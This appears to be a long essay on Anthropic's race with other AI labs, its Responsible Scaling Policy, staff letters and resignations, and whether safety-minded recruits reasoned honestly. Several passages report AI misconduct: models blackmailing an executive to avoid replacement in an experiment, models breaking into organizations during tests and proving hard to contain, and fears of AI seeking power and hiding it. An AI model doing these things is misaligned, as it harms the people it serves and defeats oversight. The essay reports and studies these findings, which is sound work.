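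If Anthropic had an informal rule against leading, it ended in March 2024, when the company released Claude 3 Opus and reported that it beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. That June, Claude 3.5 Sonnet became many programmers' first choice. In October, Anthropic let developers try a model that operated a computer by looking at the screen and moving the cursor, before OpenAI or Google offered one. Ten years earlier, safety researchers might well have hoped that nobody would rush to build an AI that acts on its own over the internet.

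### The Responsible Scaling Policy

In September 2023 Anthropic made its most specific promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, an idea it borrowed from the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level came with security measures and limits on use. If a model reached a level before the matching protections were ready, Anthropic would pause training or delay release until they were. The main revisions since then were these:

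| Version | What Anthropic added or changed | What it dropped or weakened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Listed the capabilities that would trigger stronger protections | The promise to define level 4 before training level 3 models; a three-month limit between rounds of tests, which became six |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for more serious weapons risks and split the one for automated AI research in two | Nothing major |
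| 2.2, May 2025 | Narrowed the security standard for level 3 | The duty to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Added a public safety roadmap and regular risk reports | The promise to stop if protections weren't ready, whatever competitors did |

The timing of version 2.2 looks bad because it lowered the standard about a week before Anthropic had to meet it with the release of Claude Opus 4, the first model to get level 3 protections. On the other hand, Anthropic switched the protections on before its tests had shown they were necessary, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. The protections included filters for such requests and limits on how fast data could leave the company's servers.

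Version 3.0 removed the conditional promise to stop training, which had made the policy unusual. Kaplan told TIME that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping while competitors went ahead. Under the new text, the company would delay development if it thought that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The original promise had been in place for 29 months, and no training run was publicly known to have been stopped because of it.

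Kaplan may be right that one lab's pause would achieve little, but that was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic cited its promise to pause as a reason to trust it. The promise was valuable only if the company would keep it when doing so required sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew it as that time came closer.

One employee who joined in 2021 keeps a private list of events that would make them resign, including a severe or willful violation of the scaling policy. After version 3.0 of the policy, a critic asked what could still count as a violation if the company can change any rule that becomes too burdensome. The question is fair because Anthropic followed its own procedure for making changes and has formally violated very little of the policy.

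The Long-Term Benefit Trust is another check on the leadership. Its members own no shares in Anthropic and can elect most of the company's board. The trust's early choices included Jay Kreps, who runs a software company, and Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix. Anthropic praised both for their experience building large businesses. Critics suspect that the leadership strongly influences whom the trust picks, though the trust's legal power is real.

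### Which practices spread

If Anthropic started a race to the top, other labs should have copied its safety practices. At first they did. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish similar policies. Meta and xAI did so in 2025. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, but it shares the credit with METR, which had developed the idea, and with the British government, which asked companies for such policies before its 2023 summit.

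The companies were less reliable about keeping to them. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published a safety report on the model, and British politicians accused it of breaking the Seoul promise. The following month OpenAI gave itself permission to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without similar protections. In May xAI missed its own deadline for a final policy. In 2026 Anthropic made its promise to pause depend on its competitors, moving toward the position OpenAI had taken ten months earlier.

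California has since turned part of the practice into law. SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide whether the framework ever requires them to stop. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. The year before, it had asked legislators to weaken SB 1047, a stricter bill, by removing the state's power to act before any harm occurred. After legislators made many of the changes Anthropic wanted, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it.

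Rivals copied Anthropic's products at least as quickly as its safety policies. In November 2024 Anthropic released a standard way to connect models to other software, and by the next spring OpenAI and Google had said they would support it. Both also released coding agents within a few months of Anthropic's Claude Code. A frontier company influences its competitors in everything it does well, and Anthropic has been very good at building agents.

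### Where Anthropic paid for being different

The best evidence that Anthropic differs from other companies is its dispute with the US Department of Defense. Anthropic had a military contract worth up to $200 million and had been early to put its models on classified networks. In early 2026 it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without a person's decision. The government ended the relationship and labeled the company a supply chain risk, a penalty it normally reserves for firms linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, while OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department. The dispute shows that Anthropic will sometimes lose a large customer over a principle, though it wasn't about losing control of AI, the danger that first brought many of the founders to the field.

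Anthropic also publishes unflattering findings about its own models. In one 2025 experiment, a model managing email for a fictional company learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, and leading models from Google, OpenAI and xAI did so in about 80 percent or more. A member of the alignment team later explained that the exercise was meant for policymakers and that the researchers wanted results "visceral enough to land with people", according to a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces. In Dai's terms, the experiment made an obscure problem legible, though critics can call it theater.

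In April 2026 Anthropic again held back a model, Claude Mythos Preview. It was so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic gave it first to companies that could use it to fix their own software. That summer Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during tests, and OpenAI made a similar announcement about a week apart from Anthropic's. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that both companies paused some of their evaluations while they improved their monitoring. Anthropic said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", but its response was hard to distinguish from OpenAI's.

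### Calls to slow down

In early June 2026 Anthropic said the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* reports that it wanted the major developers and governments, especially those of the United States and China, to stop at the same time under a system that outsiders could verify. BizPac Review's *Anthropic calls for slowdown in global AI development* (2026) quotes its warning that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up. About a week later, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*, Altman and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international body able to slow development when needed. OpenAI seems to have followed Anthropic here, at least in what it said.

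In the staff letter of 28 July, signatories asked the US government to back joint work with other countries on tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". These tools would include ways to check that a rival has slowed down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause, and thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes the request as preparation for future coordination. That made the letter easy to sign for people who planned to keep building in the meantime.

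At least five of Anthropic's eight founders signed *Pacing the Frontier*. So did Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, and Jacob Coxon, who works on pretraining. John Schulman, whose OpenAI team built ChatGPT, is the first signatory listed.

Anthropic had by far the most signatories, but the two companies were closer in the share of staff who signed. The letter drew 533 of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees, about a tenth, and 330 of OpenAI's 4,500, about 7 percent. The gap would probably be bigger if Anthropic had retained a uniquely worried staff, although some employees at either company may have feared signing and others may have thought the letter too weak. By September the total had passed 1,300, but a letter to the government doesn't require any signatory to act first.

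### Coxon's resignation

Coxon went further on 8 September and resigned. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. He accused both his employers of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't deeply taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it well but believed they had to reach superintelligence first because no one else would act responsibly.

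Fear of AI doesn't seem to have brought Jacob Coxon into the field, although journalists presented him as a safety-minded insider. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on GPT-4o, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*. *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, a TIME interview (Booth, 2026), describes him as a Cambridge mathematics graduate who moved into AI. Asked whether he regretted his work, he said "Definitely", but added that the world had looked very different three years earlier and that it takes time to absorb the danger emotionally. He gave no hint that he had entered the field to reduce that danger.

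Fear did influence his next move. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reports that he told the Wall Street Journal he went to Anthropic because it was known for its safety efforts. There he continued to work on pretraining. Safety motivated him to join Anthropic, though not to enter AI, and his case shows how a reputation for safety can help a lab hire people to make its models more capable. His move probably had little effect on the industry as a whole, because he had been doing the same work for a competitor.

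Anthropic also attracts researchers for reasons other than safety. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined Anthropic's pretraining team in May 2026 because he expected the next few years of language models to be "especially formative".

Much of what Coxon said about Anthropic was favorable. He found its safety work earnest, and he told Axios' *Scoop* that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He said people there debated the dangers openly, while OpenAI was more guarded, partly because so much leaked. He complained that Anthropic's safety work, though earnest, couldn't withstand the pressure around it, a distinction that The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* drew. He expected a company under pressure to start skipping steps in its oversight. He also thought that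 "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead.

He had been at Anthropic for only four months, too short a time to see how it had changed. But he left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain by making its technology sound powerful. He did keep his equity in OpenAI.

Two senior colleagues then publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence, and he didn't think it was clear that one was on the way. He considered the risk from present models low, but feared superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. Anthropic had said that such self-improvement was happening faster than it expected.

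Sam Marks wrote that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years. He added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026) quotes him as saying that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

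Nolan reports that the closest thing either lab has to a plan for superintelligence is to have more powerful models work out how to make their successors safe. Ngo says Anthropic has pushed hard toward automating alignment research in this way. He expects this work to speed up self-improving AI much more than its supporters think, since a model good at alignment research will also be good at capabilities research. If he is right, Anthropic's main hope of solving the problem Hubinger described will also make that problem arrive sooner.

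Anthropic's openness is still worth something. It's hard to imagine the head of safety at an ordinary company confirming that its product might kill everyone. A month later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. The researchers said the company was putting its interests before safety. OpenAI said they had broken rules on sensitive information and that the firings were unrelated to speaking out. Anthropic has had unhappy departures too. Landymore reports in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that Mrinank Sharma, who led its research on safeguards, resigned earlier in 2026 with a public letter warning of a world "in peril".

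### A better lab, or one more racer?

By late 2026 Anthropic was often setting the frontier rather than trying to keep up with it. In November its Claude Fable 5.2 reached the highest score yet on Epoch AI's combined index of capabilities, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it the following week. According to a securities filing that Fortune reported on that month, Anthropic, by then listed on the Nasdaq, took in $17 billion in the third quarter, about twelve times as much as a year before, and had committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

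These figures fit very well with the view that Anthropic is racing the other labs. Anthropic began by holding back a chatbot, but it now has to sell enough AI to pay for those data centers. It also gave OpenAI and Google a strong competitor, and several people who might have argued for caution at OpenAI left to found it.

There is also good evidence that Anthropic behaved differently. It published the first scaling policy, gave up business over how the military could use its models, and lets employees say alarming things. Without its example, some of its rivals would probably have published less about their own safety plans. But other labs mostly adopted the practices that required little sacrifice. The most demanding one, a promise to stop regardless of what other labs did, never became an industry norm, and Anthropic has abandoned it. So Anthropic has been more open than its competitors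 and, on some questions, more principled, but it has not been noticeably slower since 2024.

Anthropic may now face a harder test than in 2022, when it held Claude back while it had few customers and patient investors, because it would have to explain the same decision to shareholders. On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees of both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both labs had found those models hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model in-house doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

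## Whether the recruits erred honestly or reasoned toward what suited them

Someone who thinks a lab's strongest models are too dangerous to release, and keeps working there, may have weighed the options and decided that leaving would make things worse. Or they may have stayed because of the salary, the colleagues and the access. Outsiders can't easily tell which, and often the person can't either, but the reason affects what they will do next.

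Suppose that in 2018 a researcher saw a 60 percent chance that larger language models would help safety more than they hurt it by speeding up AI, and the models turned out to hurt more. That outcome is only weak evidence against the researcher's judgment, and we might still want their advice in 2027. But suppose an impartial estimate would have been 30 percent, and the researcher's wish to work on the most exciting project in the field raised it to 60. The same wish will distort their next estimate, probably by more, since the pay and the power have grown. Ngo says he cares significantly more about this kind of distortion than about how much the recruits sped up AI, because the integrity of a few decision-makers will probably shape the coming decades.

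### Arguments that can justify almost anything

Ngo traces the trouble to a style of reasoning in which many recruits judged an action by comparing its expected effects with what would have happened without it. They couldn't observe what would have happened, so they had to imagine it. A researcher with a job offer from a lab can imagine that the lab will otherwise hire someone careless, that a worse company will get ahead, or that a few years inside will bring influence over safety policy. All of these are possible, but the researcher can't check any of them before answering the offer, and it is easy to dwell on whichever one favors taking the job.

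In a comment on *What just happened?*, Ngo gives a deliberately simplified history of how such arguments accumulated at OpenAI. Christiano began with theory about the hard part of alignment, then worked on human feedback, which he justified as groundwork for better supervision methods. Amodei scaled up language models partly because research like Christiano's needed stronger ones. If each justification had a 50% chance of being right, the scaling had a 25% chance of helping with the original problem but was almost certain to advance capabilities. People still came to see Amodei as a central example of someone who cared about alignment, which Ngo thinks helped Amodei build Anthropic.

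Colleagues could have caught these mistakes. Ngo says they didn't because the safety community was extremely afraid of publicly criticizing powerful people and had strong norms of assuming that others argued in good faith. Those norms make discussions pleasant and often productive, but they leave no polite way to suggest that someone is lying or fooling himself.

Ngo proposes treating appeals to very uncertain counterfactuals as rationalization by default. He would make exceptions for people who have shown enough integrity that others can trust them to expose an employer's bad behavior or oppose a boss's harmful research plan. A commenter he calls Lukas replied that he saw no great alternative to reasoning about what might happen. Lukas would rather have people do their best at it, with some rationalization, than have a community so strict that it rules out many good plans. Ngo's rule also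 has the problem that someone who turns down a lab job to slow AI is relying on a counterfactual too, since they assume nobody equally able will take it. Applied evenly, the rule would discredit that reason for staying out along with the reasons for joining, and leave only arguments from ordinary ethics, like Wentworth's.

### Pessimization

Ngo calls what happened pessimization, the opposite of optimization. A person or group pessimizes when it tends to bring about the reverse of its stated goal.

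Safety-motivated recruits can end up advancing AI capabilities without acting in bad faith. Someone who builds a device to deflect asteroids away from Earth also gives others a way to steer one toward it. Ngo thinks early warnings about AGI backfired in a similar way. The people who gave them could suggest little that was useful for listeners to do, and some of the attention they attracted went into founding AGI labs. But he also uses "backfire" for groups that sabotage themselves. Members may fear success because their standing depends on the problem continuing, or flout the group's values to show that they are powerful enough to get away with it.

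The concept of pessimization covers both honest and dishonest failure, so even conclusive proof that the safety community had pessimized would not establish whether its members had deceived themselves.

One commenter objected that doing less for a goal than one could have isn't the same as working against it. They thought the charge of pessimization was more plausible against Anthropic's founders, who may have drawn people out of safety research and into capabilities.

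A defender of Ngo replied that it matters what people said at the start. If they promised to advance alignment ahead of capabilities, and later argued that putting careful people in power would make up for not doing so, the defender considered the change "an amber flag". It seems to me that such a change is evidence that they reasoned toward what suited them, though people also change plans for legitimate reasons.

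*"Pessimization" is Just Ordinary Failure*, a reply to Ngo on LessWrong, offers plainer explanations. Activists choose problems where powerful forces already oppose them, so they sometimes lose. Sometimes opponents magnify a single mistake, or opportunists borrow the activists' language to raise money. The essay argues that a movement should fairly be compared with whatever would have replaced it, in this case futurists who were enthusiastic about AI and hardly noticed the risks. Ngo agreed that the word could become a way to demoralize anyone who attempts something difficult. He also said it should count significantly against the concept if he fails to pin down its mechanisms more precisely.

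### How incentives change beliefs

Jan Kulveit, whose Prague group kept its ideas for improving language models to itself, thinks calls for integrity underestimate the problem. In his account, people rarely decide to help kill everyone for money. Status, pay and access gradually change what they believe, until the rewarding choice looks harmless or even helpful. Intelligence doesn't protect them, because "the justification engine just produces smarter justifications". They act sincerely on their new beliefs and pass them on to colleagues.

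If Kulveit is right, asking whether a recruit was sincere won't reveal much, since a person whose beliefs have shifted will pass any test of sincerity. He also doubts that willpower is a good solution. He thinks people who resist often let fear of catastrophe override everything else in their minds, much as some people avoid sex for fear of hell, and that this is unhealthy and bad for original research. He would rather change the incentives than rely on people to make sacrifices.

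Wentworth says he treats any attraction to conventional status as a trap, but he suspects that most people have to learn this from bad experience.

People get credit for what they do and almost none for what they decline to do, and this incentive is especially hard to change. Kulveit's example is Daniel Kokotajlo, whom many people admire for leaving OpenAI and warning the public about it. If Kokotajlo had been more farsighted, he would never have joined, and few people would have listened to him. Ngo concedes that his own criticism gets some of its attention because he worked at OpenAI.

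Outsiders also can't easily tell a researcher who turned down a lab from one the lab would never have hired. One commenter suggested that people with dangerous ideas could post a coded fingerprint of each idea and reveal it once others had found it. Another had considered this but concluded that proving an idea was any good would take too much work. Ngo still thinks a small community that rewarded restraint would achieve more over time, even if it lost the members who couldn't do without money or status.

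### The evidence for bent reasoning

Ngo's most damaging example is an argument he heard Altman make in 2022 or 2023, and which Altman also made in a blog post, that faster progress in algorithms would make AI safer by reducing the computing overhang. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous amounts of money for new chip factories. Altman had promised slower progress later on, and more chips would undo that benefit.

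Altman may have changed his mind, perhaps because ChatGPT had shown how much demand there was. But safety researchers had been relying on the earlier argument, so an honest change of mind was worth announcing. Ngo concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives.

That is evidence about Altman, but it also shows that many of the recruits believed him when they had reason not to. Ngo says he reacted at the time by "flinching away" from the possibility that he could no longer take Altman's claims at face value. He blames this partly on Altman's unusually earnest manner and partly on his own wish for approval from powerful people. Yet an OpenAI researcher who commented on Ngo's post remembers objecting to the overhang argument at the time, and saying "i told you so" when the company's investments in chips came to light. So it was possible to see the argument's weakness while working at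 OpenAI.

Ngo's confession deserves more weight than his accusations because it is unflattering to him, though it may also incline him to see his own failings in other people.

OpenAI also directly pressured people not to criticize it. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported on the agreement it asked departing employees to sign. According to the passage Willison reproduces, the agreement forbade them from ever criticizing the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign could lose all the equity they had earned, which was likely worth millions of dollars. Kokotajlo had left that April without signing, giving up equity that made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. After the report, OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their equity or enforce the ban on criticism.

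A former employee could sign an agreement and still privately think the company reckless, so the agreements are evidence of pressure on what people said more than on what they believed. But they did affect what other people believed, because someone deciding whether to join or fund OpenAI could hear from contented staff, while many of those with the most to complain about had a financial reason to keep quiet.

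At DeepMind the pressure came from public relations. A former member of its communications and policy staff, who started there in 2018, says the company guided researchers to dismiss questions about extinction as science-fiction alarmism and turn the conversation to health or climate. Changing this took months of internal argument. The former employee attributes the resistance to people in the middle layers of the organization who didn't understand how near AGI might be, rather than to its leaders.

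### The evidence for honest mistakes

Yudkowsky praised some of the early work on human feedback. He has no stake in OpenAI and considers its founding a disaster, so self-interest can't explain his approval. He liked the 2020 paper on summarization because its researchers realized that their method would break down if they pushed it too hard, then measured how far they could go. His praise was narrower than an endorsement of human feedback as a plan for alignment. Still, when a commenter pointed out the praise, Ngo called it surprising and useful, and moved somewhat toward thinking the work had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

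Several of the recruits later gave up the rewards that supposedly shaped their thinking. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, before ChatGPT made it famous, and founded the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that works mainly on theory. Jacob Hilton, one of the lead researchers on WebGPT, joined him there. The center also started a project to test models for dangerous abilities, which became METR. Christiano then went to work on AI safety for the US government, and Irving did the same in Britain.

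Ngo gives Christiano and Irving only a little credit for moving to government, because government offers a different kind of power. That criticism hardly applies to Christiano and Hilton leaving OpenAI for a small theory group. If their beliefs had simply followed money and status, they would have found reasons to stay. Their departures are weaker evidence about their earlier choices, since someone who reasoned badly in 2018 could have reasoned well by 2021.

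The simplest explanation is that these were very hard questions and people got them wrong. Wei Dai, who thinks humans are generally bad at strategy, points out that Yudkowsky's institute spent years planning to build a self-improving AI with a small team. No lab was paying the institute's staff to believe in that plan. Ngo replies that the plan at least did little damage when it stalled, because it began with theory. Another commenter suggests that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, so almost any effort to work on both would have advanced capabilities more.

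Ngo's strongest general evidence is that so many of the recruits' arguments favored building more powerful AI. Honest errors ought to go in both directions. But the labs' hiring would produce this pattern even if nobody's reasoning was self-serving. If joining a lab slightly increases the danger, and 100 people each make an honest but imprecise estimate of its effect, 40 might wrongly conclude that joining would help, and 30 of them might take jobs. Everyone who joined for safety reasons would then sincerely believe the same mistaken argument, and the people who could correct them would work elsewhere. The incentives that Kulveit describes would make the mistake harder to notice.

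To tell honest error from self-deception, Ngo proposes that people say publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and admit when those beliefs turn out to be false. He argues that if Amodei had publicly stated an intention not to advance the frontier, Anthropic's employees could have responded when the company began advancing it. In August 2026, Ngo noted that no employees had publicly resigned over the change. Coxon resigned the next month, though over the race in general. Marks has come closer than most to meeting Ngo's standard by giving up the overhang argument and describing what would make him rethink his career.

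Without more statements of that kind, the evidence that interests affected what the recruits said in public is much stronger than the evidence that interests determined which research they believed in.

### Christiano returns to OpenAI

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The foundation announced that he would also serve on its Safety and Security Committee and attend meetings of the company's board as a nonvoting observer. He was then a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced models. He will recuse himself there from everything concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations, including those of other companies' models.

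Christiano said he was joining because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it responded well. He put the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three, and called these numbers a rough statement of his beliefs. He mainly feared that AI would soon automate AI research while developers were still training it to get as much reward as it could, which might lead it to seek power and hide what it had done. If automated research produced superintelligence without better alignment, he expected people to lose control of it permanently, and thought most of them could die. He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk acceptable.

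He doesn't sound like someone who has talked himself into believing that his new colleagues have things under control. He also said that his joining neither endorsed nor criticized OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behavior they can verify.

Ngo was "sad and disappointed". He wrote that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and himself, to behave with low integrity. He took the appointment as a commitment not to speak honestly about what AGI companies are doing. He also resigned his membership of Constellation, a hub for AI safety researchers, because he considers Christiano the biggest influence on its strategy.

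Some evidence supports his worry about candor. A commenter noted that Christiano had softened his statement because he was becoming a director, but still found it starker than his earlier public writing. When asked, Christiano also confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard departure agreement, which he had never publicly mentioned. He said he had held no OpenAI equity when he joined the government and still held none, and he disputed one critic's reading of the terms.

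Another commenter defended a division of labor in which some thoughtful people give up speaking freely in public so they can urge powerful institutions to act sensibly, while others stay independent. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the institutions let the first group do.

On paper, Christiano's committee can require safety measures and stop the release of a model, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors OpenAI's promises to state regulators. Under OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can block a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in Musk's lawsuit that it had formally requested two delays, that its questions had caused others, and that nobody had pushed back.

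The committee also has serious weaknesses. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. It is also unclear whether OpenAI told them about the earlier failures that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June, more than three weeks before the company disclosed the attack, but advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. A power to block releases wouldn't have prevented the attack, because it happened during testing.

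The committee's history gives further reason for caution. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reports that Altman was to lead the committee when OpenAI created it, weeks after he had dismantled the company's AI safety team. Helen Toner, who served on an earlier board and voted to fire Altman, said he had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, which made it practically impossible to know how well those processes were working (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI said it was disappointed that she kept returning to the subject, and pointed to an independent review of the firing.

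OpenAI had to appoint someone by late October 2026, because its agreements with regulators required a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano met that requirement. The two directors added before him both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. He is likely to understand a safety report better than another director like them would, and he has less reason to go easy on the company. That is a good argument for taking the seat, but Ngo distrusts arguments that compare a person with whoever would otherwise take the job. This one leaves out what OpenAI gains from Christiano's reputation, which already made the company look more responsible when he worked there.

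Outsiders may find it hard to learn who was right. The public learned of the committee's two formal delays from Kolter's testimony in a lawsuit. Christiano may get no credit if he helps stop a dangerous release, and few people will be in a position to notice if he slowly comes to accept risks he would once have opposed. One commenter had trusted him to resign and say why if the role proved useless. The commenter began to doubt this after hearing about the old departure agreement, but found Christiano's explanation reasonable.

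## What the record says about the next person's career

Far more people are deciding whether to apply to an AI safety training program, or whether to accept a lab job that one led to, than will ever have to decide whether to join OpenAI's board. The field's history seems to be a warning for them, but most of it concerns founders, investors and senior researchers who started in the 2010s. There is much less evidence about ordinary recruits, and it is more recent.

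### Where recruits end up

Some of the best data come from MATS, a training program that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers. In 2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, the last of which finished in the summer of 2023. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) reports 72 responses. Of these respondents, 49 percent had jobs or internships in alignment or AI control (keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it is misaligned). Another 29 percent were doing independent alignment research. One person, or 1.4 percent, was working on capabilities.

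MATS first put that last figure at 7 percent, counting five people. Two of them hadn't finished the program early enough to belong in the survey, and two others had answered too late for the statistics. Including the late answers would make the figure 4 percent, so two people can triple the result in a sample this small.

The 72 respondents were 46 percent of the alumni, so about 85 people didn't answer. Someone who has left safety for capabilities may be less likely to fill in a form from a safety program. If one in ten of those 85 worked on capabilities, the share among all alumni would be about 6 percent.

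The labels are a bigger problem than the missing answers. People on safety teams at the big labs generally chose "alignment/control", however much their work helped the company's products. Christiano, Irving and Amodei could all have ticked that box in 2018, so a survey like this one would have missed most of the acceleration that critics now blame on them. The capabilities label is no clearer. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* lists, among the people who chose it, someone on Anthropic's pretraining team and someone at an incubator working on startups meant to boost AI safety.

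Other counts are similar. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* followed 36 people who stayed on for extra months of research. Within five months, 61 percent worked full-time on AI safety and 22 percent did some work related to it. An independent analyst reviewed the profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programs, a third of them from MATS, and estimated that about 30, or 4.5 percent, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. The analyst worked quickly, with help from AI tools and no formal definition of a safety job.

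A newer MATS survey, from 2025, has 123 respondents, but MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were the most likely to answer. Its figures on employers are also hard to believe. In one cohort, all 18 respondents appear under "frontier lab" and 94 percent under "AI safety org". Unless nearly everyone had two jobs, at least one of those categories must include something broader than a current employer.

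All of these sources start too late to include the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. They also leave out people who joined a lab without going through a program and people whom the programs turned down. About 2,200 people applied for MATS's summer 2026 cohort, and about 120 got offers. Many of the 120 might have gone into safety work anyway, and the careers of the other 2,080 or so would be the best available evidence on that. MATS acknowledges the gap in *Impact Analyst* (2026), a job advertisement which says that the organization directs tens of millions of dollars a year toward safety research and that its reading of its own impact is "still more qualitative than it should be".

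Some MATS alumni are unsure whether the program changed their careers for the better. One told MATS that they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without the program, and was less than 70 percent confident that this was a good thing.

### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

80,000 Hours has probably influenced more of these decisions than any other adviser. In June 2023, its *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* said that "many roles" at the labs had high potential to reduce risk, and it listed the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance as an advantage. The current version, which dates mostly from August 2024, says "some roles" and drops governance from the list. It adds that a wish to influence a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to join. 80,000 Hours said that events in the intervening year had made it more concerned about working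 for these companies.

In early 2024 an 80,000 Hours staff member was still writing that a lab job could be the best step for some readers "even in non-safety roles". The revised article says that the great majority of jobs at these companies, including those in sales, fundraising and human resources, mainly speed up progress toward transformative AI. It recommends avoiding them unless the reader trusts the company's leadership a great deal. 80,000 Hours also reports that some companies have suggested that applicants for risk-reducing roles try out for other roles instead, so a recruit can end up in capabilities work without seeking it.

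This was a real change, but 80,000 Hours never concluded that worried people should stay away. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work that mainly accelerates AI, with exceptions. It also discloses ties that give readers reason to be careful with its advice. It recommends an article by Holden Karnofsky on what AI companies can do. Karnofsky co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder and is married to Anthropic's president, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

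### The dispute over OpenAI's job listings

Some of the pressure on 80,000 Hours came from its own readers. In July 2024, Raymond Arnold argued in *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* that OpenAI had been manipulative and reckless, and that effective altruists should stop recruiting for it for free. Two waves of alignment researchers had left, some saying they had lost confidence in the company. Arnold accepted that a few people might do good there, but he thought they would need unusual skill and a clear plan, and that a job board was a poor way to find them.

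The head of the job board answered that a listing wasn't an endorsement. After that spring's news about OpenAI, the board had limited its listings for the company to information security and direct safety work. The head argued that good security staff would be useful even at a reckless company, because its models should still be protected from theft.

Arnold asked how 80,000 Hours would know if an OpenAI job labeled "alignment" mainly improved the company's products. The head of the job board mostly trusted OpenAI's descriptions of its teams, but said that a team would lose its listings if it published no relevant safety research for about a year. A team could at least fail that test, but the test wouldn't catch a case like InstructGPT, whose makers published a great deal of relevant research and also improved the product.

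Another participant raised a better objection, that OpenAI was the most famous AI company in the world, so anyone qualified for its safety team already knew about it. The listing could influence only people who were undecided, by suggesting that 80,000 Hours approved. Many readers do seem to have taken the board that way. In an earlier Twitter poll with 140 votes, 55 percent said they hadn't known that the board included jobs meant only to build experience, and that this was important. The voters aren't a fair sample of job seekers, but they probably follow 80,000 Hours more closely than most.

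By August the job board had changed its note on OpenAI from "we recommend specific positions" to "we post specific opportunities". It kept the listings but warned of the risk of doing harm and of concerns about how the company treated its staff. Arnold agreed with a commenter that OpenAI probably didn't care either way, which limits what anyone can conclude from the episode. Nobody has shown that the new note changed how many recruits joined the company.

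### From Epoch AI to Mechanize

Some people reach capabilities work by leaving a safety organization to start a company. Tamay Besiroglu co-founded Epoch AI in 2022 to study what drives AI progress and forecast its effects. In April 2025 he and two other Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, launched Mechanize, which builds simulated workplaces in which AI agents can learn to do people's jobs. Its stated aim is to automate the whole economy. In *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, Dyos (2025) quotes the head of the campaign group PauseAI US telling Besiroglu, "You are a traitor."

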